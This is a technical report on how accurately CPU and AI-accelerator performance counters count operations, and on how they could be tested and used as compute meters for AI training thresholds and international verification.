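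People cheat for status as well as money. *AccTEE* (Goltzsche, Nieke and colleagues, 2019) discusses projects such as Folding@home, in which volunteers lend their computers to scientific research. Some participants submit false results to climb the leaderboard, so projects often run the same task several times to check the answers. Reliable measurement inside a protected environment could avoid some of that repeated work.

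AccTEE counts instructions because processor time is hard to compare across machines. The same program may take twice as long on an older machine, so a provider with a lower hourly price could cost more overall. Time is also hard to measure inside SGX, the Intel technology that AccTEE uses for its enclaves, because a request for the time has to pass through software outside the enclave, and that software can delay the request.

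AccTEE requires the program to be in WebAssembly, a portable format that other software translates into the processor's own instructions. It adds code that counts the WebAssembly instructions as they run. The total does not depend on which processor the provider owns, so customers can compare providers. Goltzsche and colleagues report that the accounting slowed programs by at most 10%.

*S-FaaS* describes a similar method by Zhang and colleagues. Their compiler reserves a processor register for the count and adds an instruction at the start of each basic block, a run of instructions with no branch into or out of the middle. If a loop consists of one 12-instruction block and runs a million times, the added instruction increases the count by 12 each time, for a total of 12 million. As in the modified version of rr, interrupts can't add to the count.

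Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that clock cycles would measure the processor's work more accurately, but a count of instructions was good enough for their purpose. A customer who pays by the instruction would have reason to prefer instructions that each do more work.

Hardware counters could count retired instructions with much less overhead, but the operating system normally controls them. Goltzsche and colleagues explain that a customer who trusts only the enclave can't trust measurements taken outside it. The same applies to a hardware count that reaches the enclave through the provider's operating system, however accurate the counter. HPCCFA can use hardware counters because its trusted monitor controls them directly.

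A measurement made inside an enclave creates the opposite problem, because the provider can't see how the enclave produced it. AccTEE uses remote attestation, in which the processor's maker vouches for a signed statement of what code the enclave contains. The provider and customer can both confirm that it contains the accounting code they agreed on, and WebAssembly's separation of memory keeps the customer's program from changing the count. Both sides still have to trust Intel, where one of AccTEE's authors worked, and the security of SGX.

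### Accurate counters and authentic readings

A counter is accurate if its value matches the true number of events. A reading is authentic if it came from the stated counter on the stated chip, with the stated settings and over the stated period, and nobody has changed it since.

Suppose a program performs 10 trillion operations, but a faulty counter records 12 trillion and the chip digitally signs that figure. The signature is valid even though the count is wrong. On another chip, the counter correctly records 10 trillion, but the owner reports 6 trillion. A signed reading would expose the owner's false report, but a signature would not reveal the first chip's faulty counter. Testing the counter on a program with a known operation count would reveal the fault, but could not guarantee that the owner will report future readings honestly.

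On an ordinary CPU, whoever controls the operating system or hypervisor can configure the counters or withhold them. Signing only the number is therefore not enough, because the recipient also needs to know which event was counted and whether any readings are missing.

The people who tested CPU counters, including Weaver and colleagues, mostly ran their own machines and had no reason to deceive themselves. Their results are evidence about how accurate the counters are, but almost none about whether a reported count is authentic. A false report can also be wrong by any amount, whereas Weaver and McKee's instruction counts agreed to within 0.002% after corrections.

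Inaccuracy can also make dishonesty harder to prove. If honest counts for the same job routinely differ by 3%, someone who understates the total by 2% can blame the counter. But if the counter records the event exactly and the job always follows the same path, even a difference of one count needs another explanation.

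## How accurate are the counters in AI accelerators?

Far fewer people have tested the counters in accelerators than the ones in CPUs. The published results are mostly good. Many counts came within a fraction of a percent of the known value, and a few were almost exact. But the most relevant test, of the units that do most of the arithmetic in AI, comes from NVIDIA, which makes the chips.

A GPU has many small processors that work on the same program. NVIDIA calls them streaming multiprocessors (SMs), and one common version of its H100 has 132. Each SM contains general-purpose arithmetic units as well as tensor cores, which multiply small matrices and add up the results. In one clock cycle, the tensor cores of an H100 SM can do 4,096 operations on 16-bit numbers, while the general-purpose units can do 256 on 32-bit numbers. A compute meter for AI therefore mainly needs an accurate count from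 the tensor cores, or from the matrix units in other companies' accelerators.

### Programs with a known number of operations

Barry and colleagues also ran the Counter Analysis Toolkit on AMD's MI250X, the accelerator in the Frontier supercomputer. Each test program did one kind of arithmetic, such as addition or square roots, on 16-, 32- or 64-bit numbers. The events they selected gave identical values in every run. For each size, a combination of four events gave the total operation count with practically no error.

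Interpreting the counts still required knowing what each event includes. One MI250X event covers both additions and subtractions, so no combination of events could separate the two. A fused multiply-add raises its event by one on the MI250X but by two on Intel, so someone who reused the Intel formula could miss up to half of the operations. The tests covered the MI250X's vector units but not its matrix units.

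Matrix multiplication makes a good test of tensor cores because the number of operations is easy to calculate. If one matrix has *M* rows and *K* columns and the other has *K* rows and *N* columns, the result contains *M* × *N* numbers, and each takes *K* multiplications and *K* additions:

operations = 2 × *M* × *N* × *K*

*Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) compares this figure with the operations counted on NVIDIA's H100 and GB200. The researchers, who all work for NVIDIA, read the counts with Nsight Compute, the company's tool for studying individual GPU programs.

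The counts were usually higher than the formula's result because the software divides the output matrix into rectangular tiles and fills any incomplete tiles with zeros. For example, suppose the tiles are 128 by 256 and the output matrix has 4,100 rows and 4,100 columns. The software needs 33 tiles in one direction and 17 in the other, which cover 4,224 by 4,352 numbers. The chip does the arithmetic for the whole area, 9.4% more than the user asked for.

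For matrices with at least 4,096 rows and columns, the measured excess averaged 2–3% (maximum about 9%) when the dimensions were multiples of 128 and about 5% (maximum about 12%) when they were not. For very small matrices, the excess could be over 50%. The tensor cores do multiply the padding zeros, so none of this excess is necessarily a counter error. As with discarded work on a CPU, a meter's designer would have to decide whether to count the padding.

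To check the counter itself, a tester needs to know the total number of operations, including padding. For one family of NVIDIA's matrix routines, the routine's name includes the tile sizes, so Pedersen and colleagues could calculate this total. In every case they tested, the count was within 1,000 operations of that total. Multiplying two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices takes about 137 billion operations, so at that size the error would be less than one part in 100 million. This is the best evidence so far that tensor-core counts can be accurate. But the researchers ran each multiplication only once, so they did not measure the variation between runs.

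### From busy cycles to operations

Pedersen and colleagues wanted to monitor thousands of GPUs continuously, which Nsight Compute isn't designed to do. They turned to DCGM, NVIDIA's monitoring software for data centers, which reports the share of clock cycles in which the tensor cores are busy. They estimate how much of the chip's peak performance a job is using as

utilization = share of cycles busy × (clock speed ÷ maximum clock speed)

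If the tensor cores are busy in 60% of cycles and the chip runs at 80% of its maximum speed, utilization is 48%.

They tested the estimate with 500 matrix multiplications of random sizes for each chip and number format, each run for five minutes. For these tests they sampled the counters 10,000 times a second with another NVIDIA tool. They calculated the true utilization from the number of operations each job required and the time it took. The table gives the average error in percentage points.

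| Chip | Number format | Error | Error after correcting for padding |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | FP16 (16 bits) | 1.90 | 0.06 |
| H100 | TF32 (a less precise form of 32-bit arithmetic) | 3.46 | 0.50 |
| H100 | FP8 (8 bits) | 1.58 | 0.07 |
| GB200 | FP16 | 1.08 | 1.04 |
| GB200 | TF32 | 2.10 | 1.03 |
| GB200 | FP8 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| GB200 | NVFP4 (4 bits) | 1.21 | 1.15 |

On a chip running at half its peak, one percentage point is 2% of the operations, so the corrected FP16 error on the H100 would be about 0.1%. The correction helped much less on the GB200, where the corrected estimate was about one percentage point too low. Pedersen and colleagues think the overhead of sampling so often probably caused this error. Before the correction, padding had partly offset it by raising the estimate.

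Converting utilization into operations would also require knowing the number format. The H100's peak is about 989 trillion operations a second in FP16 and twice that in FP8, so an hour at 50% utilization is about 1.8 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations in FP16 and 3.6 × 10<sup>18</sup> in FP8, even though the share of busy cycles is the same. The format the user chose isn't always a reliable guide, because NVIDIA's library may run TF32 work largely on FP16 hardware.

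Clock speed is another source of error. DCGM averages the share of busy cycles over an interval, but its clock reading is a snapshot. During one steady matrix multiplication on an H100, the clock varied between about 1,201 and 1,558 MHz, averaging 1,352 MHz, so a single reading could have been up to 15% too high or 11% too low. Averaging many readings almost removes this error. On a GB200, readings every 30 seconds for 50 minutes gave an estimate within about 0.22 percentage points of the one from readings every second.

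Using the wrong maximum clock speed can also distort utilization estimates. The H100's tensor cores reach only 1,830 MHz in the formats common in AI, although the rest of the SM can reach 1,980 MHz. Dividing by the higher figure would make the estimated utilization nearly 8% too low.

Real training jobs have no exact known count, so Pedersen and colleagues compared their counter-based estimates with the utilization that the training software reported for 608 jobs on H100s. The correlation was only 0.53, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship. Some of the disagreement came from errors in the software's calculations. For one job on 288 GPUs, the software reported 54.27% and the counters gave 25.58%. The software's calculation treated part of the model as processing 2,048 numbers at a time, when the model had first reduced them to 512. Correcting this lowered the software's figure to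 18.45%, which was well below the counters' figure.

Leaving out the 82 jobs affected by such mistakes raised the correlation to 0.78. Pedersen and colleagues conclude that large disagreements consistently came from the software. They give examples that support this, but don't explain why the two figures still differed by more than 10 percentage points in about one in six of the remaining jobs. For metering, these comparisons are much weaker evidence than the matrix tests, because neither figure is a known count.

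### Tests of memory traffic

Measurements of memory traffic can't replace a count of operations, but they could help check one. Researchers outside NVIDIA have also tested such measurements more directly. *Measuring GPU Memory Traffic on the NVIDIA GB10 Without C2C Telemetry* (Panigrahy, Kota and colleagues, 2026) studied a chip for desktop AI computers that joins a CPU and a GPU. The GPU has no memory of its own, so any data missing from its L2 cache has to come from the memory it shares with the CPU.

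The researchers moved 2 or 4 GiB of data in each test and counted the 32-byte blocks, called sectors, that passed through the L2 cache. On NVIDIA's own DGX Spark, the counts were within 0.005% of the known amounts. On an Acer computer with the same chip, the largest error was 0.28%. The Acer was running a desktop whose screen updates also read memory, and the researchers could subtract this background traffic only approximately. They ran each test three times but reported only the median, so the spread between runs is unknown.

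Panigrahy and colleagues first had to reject several counters that seemed suitable. One counted every read, including those served from the cache rather than memory. Another rose when data was copied, but it counted address translations, not bytes. Each translation corresponded to about 2,055 bytes with one kind of buffer and 3,690 with another, so a conversion factor from one program would have been badly wrong for another.

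They then took measurements on an unmodified server running the language model Mistral 7B. To generate each token (a word or part of a word), the chip has to read nearly all the model's weights, as well as stored data about the preceding text. For a prompt of 1,510 tokens, they calculated that the chip would read 13.45 GiB per token, and measured 13.47 GiB. An outsider who knew a model's size could use a similar calculation to check roughly how many tokens a chip had generated, at least when it was serving one request at a time.

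*Exploiting What NVIDIA Profilers Hide* (Wang, Liu et al., 2026) tested whether the counters on NVIDIA's H20 assign activity to the right part of the chip. The researchers kept different SMs busy for different lengths of time and had the program record the clock on each one. The counts of active cycles differed from these clock records by at most 0.2%, with a median error of 0.0%. In another test, a program read only data held in one section of the L2 cache. For every section tested, at least 99.99% of the counted sectors were in the section being read.

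### What AMD and NVIDIA promise

AMD's notice that it is still validating its counters dates back to at least January 2024, when it appeared in *MI200 performance counters and metrics* (2024). AMD also marks some counters with an asterisk to show that they need further evaluation. These counters call for the most caution, but AMD may not have finished validating the unmarked ones either.

AMD's *Pipeline metrics* warns that its measure of how many thread groups are active may be inaccurate for GPU programs that run for less than a millisecond, and that scheduling can account for a significant part of such a program's cycle count. According to AMD's *System Speed-of-Light*, counters for floating-point operations are not available on every accelerator in the range.

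NVIDIA's DCGM documentation describes measures such as the share of time the GPU is active as averages over an interval. DCGM provides them once a second by default and at most ten times a second. NVIDIA also supplies a program, dcgmproftester, that creates controlled activity so users can validate the readings themselves, but users must decide how close the readings should be. Neither company appears to publish a maximum error for its accelerator counters.

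The clearest statement about variation between runs is an informal one, in the NVIDIA developer forum thread *Why shared memory bank conflict number is not equal?* A user reports different counts from two runs of a matrix multiplication. The reply is that the counts should be equal if the program is deterministic.

### Errors from the measuring tools

Wang and colleagues list 2,785 raw counters for the H100, far more than the chip can record at once. Nsight Compute may therefore run a GPU program several times and collect different counters on each pass, according to NVIDIA's *Kernel Profiling Guide*. This should work well for counting the operations in a matrix multiplication, because that number is the same on every pass. But cache behavior can change between passes. According to a reply in *Nsight Compute*, a forum thread about conflicting cache figures, the tool may calculate two related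 rates from different passes, so they may not match. Most of the CPU tests avoided this problem by counting a few events during one ordinary run.

A meter couldn't rerun a customer's job to collect more events. Rerunning the work also changes the conditions, because Nsight Compute runs each GPU program alone, even if it might normally overlap with others. Panigrahy and colleagues add that the tool misses data copies that the driver, the software that controls the GPU, makes without starting a GPU program. They used counters that the hardware can collect in a single pass while the job runs normally.

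The single-pass counters are slightly less accurate, according to a reply in *What's the difference between metrics of with "_realtime" and without "_realtime"?*, another thread on NVIDIA's forum. An ordinary L2 counter can increase by up to four sectors in one clock cycle. The single-pass version keeps a small running total and passes on one count for every four sectors, so a reading may be missing up to three sectors. Each section of the cache can have this error, so the total on an H100 with 80 sections would be at most 240 sectors, or 7,680 bytes, which would matter only in a very small test.

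Other methods measure only part of the chip. Wang and colleagues found a way for a GPU program to read counters as it runs, but only those of its own SM. Multiplying one SM's count by the number of SMs gives the right total only if every SM does the same amount of work. In one of their examples, the software divided a task into 128 pieces for the H20's 78 SMs, so 50 SMs received two pieces and 28 received one. Scaling up from an SM with two pieces would give 156 pieces, 22% too many, and scaling up from an SM with one would give 78, 39% too few.

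Users may also be unable to see the counts behind a result. *Leveraging NVML GPM for NVIDIA GPU Monitoring* (Wassermann, Dollenbacher and colleagues, 2026) describes an NVIDIA interface that calculates its measures from continuously running counters, so it doesn't miss short bursts of activity. However, users can't retrieve the raw counter values through it.

### Which CPU errors have a counterpart?

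Interrupts probably don't affect accelerator counts the way they affect x86 instruction counts. An x86 core seems to count an extra instruction when it returns from the operating system to the program. An accelerator's operating system runs mainly on the CPU, which also handles interrupts from timers and network cards. The conclusion that accelerator counts are unaffected is inferred from how the machines work, but the identical counts on the MI250X are consistent with it. A GPU may still pause one program to run another, and there seems to be no published test of whether this changes the counts.

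Page faults are harder to rule out. On the GB10, Panigrahy and colleagues found that when they wrote to pageable memory (ordinary memory that the operating system is free to move), the count of write sectors was 15.2% higher than expected on both computers. They could not tell whether the chip really moved more data or the counter was wrong. Page faults are one possible cause, but no one has shown this. Even if they do inflate memory counts, we can infer that they should have little effect on a count of tensor-core operations, because the data has to reach the SM before the arithmetic starts.

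Re-issued instructions caused the worst floating-point errors on CPUs, but NVIDIA's design makes re-issuing less likely. Wang and colleagues describe how each SM's scheduler chooses a group of threads that is ready to continue and leaves the others waiting for their data. The scheduler should therefore not need to issue an arithmetic instruction more than once. The tests by Pedersen and colleagues support this inference, because even the 1% to 2% overcount that Sandy Bridge showed in matrix multiplication would have been obvious in their H100 and GB200 results. But Sandy Bridge's larger errors came when data was slow to arrive, so a thorough test would need a workload that keeps the tensor cores waiting for memory most of the time.

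Some accelerator counters, like some CPU counters, clearly count internal steps, and this is well documented. For example, when the GB10 copies 2 GiB within the shared memory, the GPU reads each byte and writes it back, so the chip moves 4 GiB and the raw copy counter includes both directions. Panigrahy and colleagues divide that counter by two to get the size of the copy. As on CPUs, software can make this kind of correction once someone has worked out what unit the counter uses.

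Measuring each user's activity on a shared GPU is also a documented problem. The GB10's L2 counters combine activity from every program on the GPU, whereas a CPU's operating system can keep separate counts. On some NVIDIA GPUs, an administrator can divide the chip into partitions for different users, but the readings for each partition may be wrong. In *DCGM_FI_PROF_SM_ACTIVE is showing a value higher than 100% for MIG devices*, a user reports running NVIDIA's test program on a GPU with two partitions. DCGM reported that the SMs were active 97.7% of the time in one partition and 129.4% in the other. This is a single report, but the second figure is impossible. The same proportional error in a partition that was active 60% of the time would give a reading of about 78%, which would look plausible.

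Like event numbers on CPUs, NVIDIA's raw counters differ between chips, and Wang and colleagues had to build a separate catalog for each one. Users normally ask for a measure by name, and a closed-source NVIDIA library chooses the counters and the formula. This protects users from changes in numbering, as long as the library is right. Wang and colleagues worked out its formulas by giving it made-up counter values and studying the results.

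A tool can also apply a wrong formula to correct counts. NVIDIA's release notes for *Nsight Compute 2025.1* list a fix for an incorrect multiplier in a performance calculation for 16-bit arithmetic outside the tensor cores. There seems to be no public case of an accelerator tool giving users a completely different event from the one they requested, as KVM did on Zen processors, but such an error is plausible.

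### Missing tests

The most important missing test is an independent check of tensor-core operation counts. Anyone with access to an H100 could calculate the padded total for a matrix multiplication and compare it with the counter, as Pedersen and colleagues did. The tester should also repeat each multiplication many times and publish the spread of the counts. The tests should cover every number format, programs that spend time waiting for data, and GPUs that several users share.

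The counters for AMD's matrix units need a similar test, especially on the newer MI300. No one appears to have published a comparison of the counters in Google's TPUs with a known number of operations.

No published test has also shown that an accelerator can count operations exactly throughout a training run that lasts for weeks. In the longest comparison by Pedersen and colleagues, 6,144 GB200s trained a model for a total of 711 hours. The estimate from the counters and the figure from the training software agreed to within one percentage point on average. But the comparison would not reveal an error that both figures shared, and the counters measured busy cycles instead of operations.

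## How much error could a compute meter tolerate, and how would it be tested?

A tensor-core count within 1,000 operations of the true value would be accurate enough for almost any meter, but an estimate from busy cycles that is off by a percentage point might not be, depending on what the meter is for. People who propose compute meters have worked mostly on stopping a chip's owner from tampering with the count, and less on whether the count would be accurate even without tampering.

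### What the proposals assume

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) noted that no standard method existed for measuring and reporting computation, and called for AI companies to try a comprehensive accounting of the computation used in at least one project. *Training compute thresholds*, a more recent report for the EU, still describes a need for standardized methods.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) compares three designs for an on-chip meter. One spreads 10,000 small security blocks across the chip to track an allowance that shrinks as the chip works. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so together they would add at most 0.5% to an H100's 80 billion. Another design seals the chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a "guarantee processor" that monitors the instructions and data going in and out. The cheapest design adapts the performance counters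 that accelerators already have. Ansari considers it the weakest against a hostile owner, because chip makers built those counters for debugging and left them accessible through firmware. Ansari judges that on-chip metering as a whole still needs research and development.

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) explains how to add up operations across many chips without counting any twice. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and returns its result with a total of 3,000. If chip A added that total to its own 2,000, it would get 5,000, counting its own operations twice. To prevent this, each chip in the proposed design keeps a separate count for every chip that contributed to its data and sends the list of counts with its results.

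Petrie and Aarne take each chip's count of its own operations as given. They assume that the hardware can keep an up-to-date log, and suggest performance counters, a scan of the code the chip runs, or an estimate from power use as possible sources. They do account for one small error, which arises because a chip may keep working while it sends out data, so the list it sent first could be slightly out of date. The chip therefore adds an allowance to its entry in advance and stops sending if it exceeds the allowance. Other chips keep the highest value they have seen for each entry instead of adding the values up, so the error does not grow as the chips exchange more messages.

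O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, propose "secure meters" that, unlike ordinary performance counters, users can't reset. They specify what the meters must count, who may reset the count and how other secure parts of the chip read it, but not how accurate the count must be. They do require the chip's real-time clock to keep accurate time.

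Accuracy would matter most if the meter could stop the chip. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes hardware that would enforce limits on the number of operations. A meter that read 1% too high would stop a training run about 1% before it reached the limit, and one that read too low would let a run continue past it.

### An error budget for 10<sup>26</sup> operations

California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> "integer or floating-point operations", according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*. New York's RAISE Act, which Pozza, Scott and White say takes effect on January 1, 2027, sets the same threshold in the same words. A federal executive order also used this figure, but a later order revoked it in January 2025. The EU's AI Act sets its threshold ten times lower, at 10<sup>25</sup>.

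The definition in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run, but gives no measurement method or tolerance. The EU sets a tolerance of 30%, according to WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), and lets developers estimate their computation from either chip use or the model's design.

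To see how different errors would affect a total, suppose 10,000 identical chips share a run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations equally, so each performs 10<sup>22</sup>. If each chip averages 400 trillion operations a second, about 40% of an H100's FP16 peak, the run takes about 290 days.

| Source of error | Share of the total | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| One false count per interrupt, at the CPU rate below | 0.00003% | 3 × 10<sup>19</sup> |
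| Independent errors of 1% on each chip | 0.01% | 10<sup>22</sup> |
| One hour missing from every chip's record | 0.014% | 1.4 × 10<sup>22</sup> |
| The same 1% error on every chip | 1% | 10<sup>24</sup> |
| An estimate at the edge of the EU's margin | 30% | 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> |
| Count of the wrong event | No fixed limit | No fixed limit |

The first row assumes a CPU core that receives 1,000 interrupts a second while completing three billion instructions. An accelerator might not have this error at all. If it did, each false count could represent many operations, because a single tensor-core instruction performs many. But 1,000 false counts a second would inflate the total by only about 0.0001%, even if each added half a million operations.

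An error that grows in proportion to the work is much more serious. A 1% error amounts to 10<sup>24</sup> operations, which would take all 10,000 chips nearly three days to perform.

### Random and shared errors

Independent errors partly cancel out. If each chip's count is typically off by 1%, or 10<sup>20</sup> operations, and is as likely to be high as low, the error in the total grows with the square root of the number of chips. The square root of 10,000 is 100, so the total is typically off by 10<sup>22</sup>, or 0.01%. If a design fault makes every chip read 1% high, nothing cancels and the total is 1% high as well. When both kinds of error are present,

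typical error of the total = √(*s*<sup>2</sup> + *r*<sup>2</sup>/*N*)

where *s* is the error all the chips share, *r* is the typical independent error of one chip and *N* is the number of chips. With a shared error of 0.1% and independent errors of 1%, the total for 10,000 chips is off by about 0.1%, nearly all of it from the shared error.

Most of the large errors in CPU counts came from the processor's design, so every chip of that design would have them. The chips in a training run also do nearly the same work at the same time. Adding more chips would therefore make the total steadier but not more accurate. A regulator could correct such an error if it were always the same percentage, but Sandy Bridge's floating-point overcount ranged from 1% to several hundred percent depending on the program.

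How much shared error is acceptable depends on what the meter is used for. O'Gara and colleagues report that the computation used in the largest training runs has grown more than fourfold a year. At fourfold growth, a 1% error equals less than three days of growth and a 30% error about ten weeks. A regulator who only wanted to know roughly which models were above the threshold could accept either error. The New York definition also covers developers who have started training and intend to pass the threshold, and no meter can measure that intention.

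Detecting a hidden training run requires much more accuracy. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes compute accounting, in which inspectors add up an operator's declared jobs and check whether enough computation is left over for a violation. A million chips working at the rate above would perform about 1.3 × 10<sup>28</sup> operations a year. A secret run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations would be 0.8% of that, so if every meter read 1% low, the error would hide it.

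### Errors with no fixed limit

Some faults cause errors whose size can't be estimated in advance. A meter could give almost any total if it counts the wrong event, as KVM's did on Zen processors, or if it counts the right event only part of the time or on only some of the chips. Averaging doesn't help with these faults, and a wider tolerance would only make them harder to notice. Tests therefore have to catch them, because the error budget can't allow for them.

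Overflow can also lose most of a count, even with a 64-bit counter. Such a counter would last almost 3,000 years in Arm's example, but if it increased by one for every operation, a chip performing 400 trillion operations a second would fill it in about 13 hours. The meter would therefore have to keep track of overflows. Storing one chip's total of 10<sup>22</sup> operations takes 74 bits, and storing 10<sup>26</sup> takes 87. Petrie and Aarne reserve 96 bits (12 bytes) for each chip's entry, which is enough for either number.

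### Defining the unit and the tolerance

Any test of a meter needs an agreed definition of which operations count. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the example of recomputation, in which chips discard intermediate results to save memory and calculate them again later. A developer might declare 10<sup>25</sup> operations when the chips performed 1.5 × 10<sup>25</sup>. The difference exceeds the EU's 30% margin even with a perfect counter. The New York definition doesn't specify whether repeated calculations or the padding in a matrix multiplication count.

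The phrase "integer or floating-point operations" also leaves unclear which operations a meter should count. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) lists the peak speeds of NVIDIA's Ampere chips as 312 trillion operations a second for 16-bit floating-point numbers and 624 trillion for 8-bit integers. A meter that counted only floating-point operations would miss all of the 8-bit integer work. But a meter that counted every integer operation would include the additions a program uses to work out memory addresses. A written definition should list which instructions count and how many operations each one adds, for every number format.

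Even then, equal totals from different chips might not represent equal work. *The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI* argues that an operation on FuriosaAI's RNGD accelerator, which is built around a more general form of matrix multiplication, does more useful work than a GPU operation. This is a reason to be careful when comparing chips, but the state laws count operations regardless of how useful each one is.

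The meter's maker should publish a tolerance for the total that the regulator uses. With a tolerance of 1% and a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup>, a developer would have to stop when the meter read 9.9 × 10<sup>25</sup> to be sure of staying below the threshold. Most of the 1% should be reserved for shared errors and gaps, because independent errors barely matter in a large cluster.

### Testing before approval

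The natural test for an accelerator is a matrix multiplication whose dimensions fit the chip's tiles exactly, so there is no padding to account for. Testers should run it at two or more lengths to separate fixed error from proportional error. Suppose a test of 10 trillion operations reads 10.02 trillion and a test of 20 trillion reads 20.03 trillion. A fixed error of 10 billion plus a proportional error of 0.1% would explain both the 20 billion excess in the first test and the 30 billion excess in the second. Over months of training, the fixed error becomes negligible relative to the total, but the proportional error stays at 0.1%.

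These tests are quick. At 400 trillion operations a second, a test of 10 trillion takes a fortieth of a second. If the readings varied by 1% from run to run, a tester could repeat the test 1,000 times in under half a minute and know the average reading to within about 0.03%.

The tests should also cover conditions that the published accelerator tests left out, such as slow memory and shared chips. If customers will use the meter inside virtual machines, testers should run it there too. At least one test should last long enough for the counter to overflow, or start with the counter close to its limit.

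Testers would have to repeat the whole set of tests for each chip revision, since Nehalem miscounted conditional branches and the next design, Westmere, did not. They should also repeat it for each version of the firmware and of any software that turns raw counts into operations, because an update can change the formula without changing the chip. Testing a sample of chips is enough to find design errors, while a short test of every chip would find individual defects.

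### Checking a meter in use

A meter that passed its approval tests could still fail later, so it should run short tests in service, much as rr checks its counter before each recording. A 25-millisecond test every hour would take less than 0.001% of a chip's time. The tests should run at unpredictable times, since an owner who knew the schedule might make the meter read accurately only during tests.

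A failed test casts doubt on every reading since the last test that passed. If the example cluster were tested weekly, a failure could put 2.4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations in doubt, or 2.4% of the threshold. With daily tests, the figure would be 0.35%. An inspector could therefore choose the interval between tests to suit the tolerance.

Between tests, inspectors can compare the meter's readings with other measurements. The simplest check is against the chip's peak speed, because a chip cannot perform more operations than its peak speed multiplied by the elapsed time. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests that inspectors work out the peak themselves, by comparing the chip with a known one or scanning its circuits, in case the manufacturer is colluding with the owner. This check would catch a large overcount but no undercount.

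Petrie and Aarne recommend using several independent sources of data, since an owner would have to falsify all of them. They consider power use particularly hard to fake without modifying the hardware. Power readings are not very precise, however. According to *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, NVIDIA's stated accuracy of ±5% applies to its old Fermi and Kepler chips, and NVIDIA gives no figure for the total-energy counter on the newer GA100. Converting energy into operations adds more uncertainty, because raising the clock speed increases power use faster than it increases operations. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* warns that measurements may leave inspectors with only a "menu of options" for what the chip was doing.

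Power measurements could reveal that a meter was counting the wrong event or missing half the work, but not that it was off by 1%. Two counters on the same chip could be checked against each other more precisely, although they may share a fault. Counts of tensor-core operations and memory traffic are useful together because they come from different parts of the chip.

The record should also show when the meter was not counting. O'Gara and colleagues propose counters that can only increase and keep their values when the power goes off. Permanent memory is too slow, and wears out too quickly, to store every change in a count of operations, so they suggest saving the count at intervals, such as once an hour, and using a capacitor to power a final save if the electricity fails.

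Without the capacitor, an owner could cut the power every 59 minutes and keep the saved total from ever rising. As an alternative, O'Gara and colleagues mention rounding the count up each time the chip starts. If an H100 added an hour's worth of operations at its FP16 peak (about 3.6 × 10<sup>18</sup>) at each restart, ten restarts would add 0.36% to its share of the example run. An honest operator could probably accept that overcount, and cutting the power would no longer help anyone cheat. Inspectors could treat other gaps the same way, by assuming that the chip ran at full speed throughout the gap unless the owner could show otherwise.

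### Would a purpose-built meter do better?

One could object that this procedure is designed around the faults of CPU counters, which chip makers built for tuning software and which cover hundreds of events. A compute meter needs to count only a few events, and the most important one is unusually simple. A tensor core performs a fixed number of operations for each type of instruction, so a meter could add that number each time an instruction finishes. Retries would not add to the count, and the meter would not have to sort hundreds of kinds of x86 instruction.

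This is a strong objection. The Core2 counts stores exactly, so even an ordinary performance counter can be free of these errors, and the tensor-core results suggest that NVIDIA's counters already come close. We can reasonably expect a purpose-built meter to be more accurate than a typical CPU event counter.

A guarantee processor might not need a hardware counter. Petrie and Aarne describe a system in which the developer declares each operation, such as a matrix multiplication of a certain size, and the processor recalculates a random sample of the results to check that the chip did the work. They would like this processor to keep up with one of the 192 streaming multiprocessors on an NVIDIA Blackwell chip. The number of operations would then be calculated from the declared sizes, but a calculated total can also be wrong, as some of the training software's utilization figures were.

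A meter built for the purpose could still be inaccurate. AMD's erratum 1054 affected the count of retired instructions, even though that is one of the simplest and most widely used events on a processor. The new meter's designers would also have to make the same decisions about recomputation, padding and integers. If the meter is as simple as its supporters expect, it should pass the tests easily, so its simplicity is a better reason to set a tight tolerance than to skip the tests.

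The first compute meters may be adapted from existing performance counters, in which case they would have any errors those counters have. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip mechanisms, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to be in use. For the near term, Ansari suggests adapting existing counters where cloud providers are willing to cooperate. O'Gara and colleagues also list adapting performance counters as a research direction for secure meters.

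Stronger security could make mistakes harder to fix. Petrie and Aarne propose that a guarantee processor accept an update only after a set number of parties have signed it, so that no government can change the rules alone. NVIDIA could correct a wrong multiplier for 16-bit arithmetic in an ordinary software release, but if the meter were governed by an international agreement, the same correction might need the consent of a country that benefited from the error.
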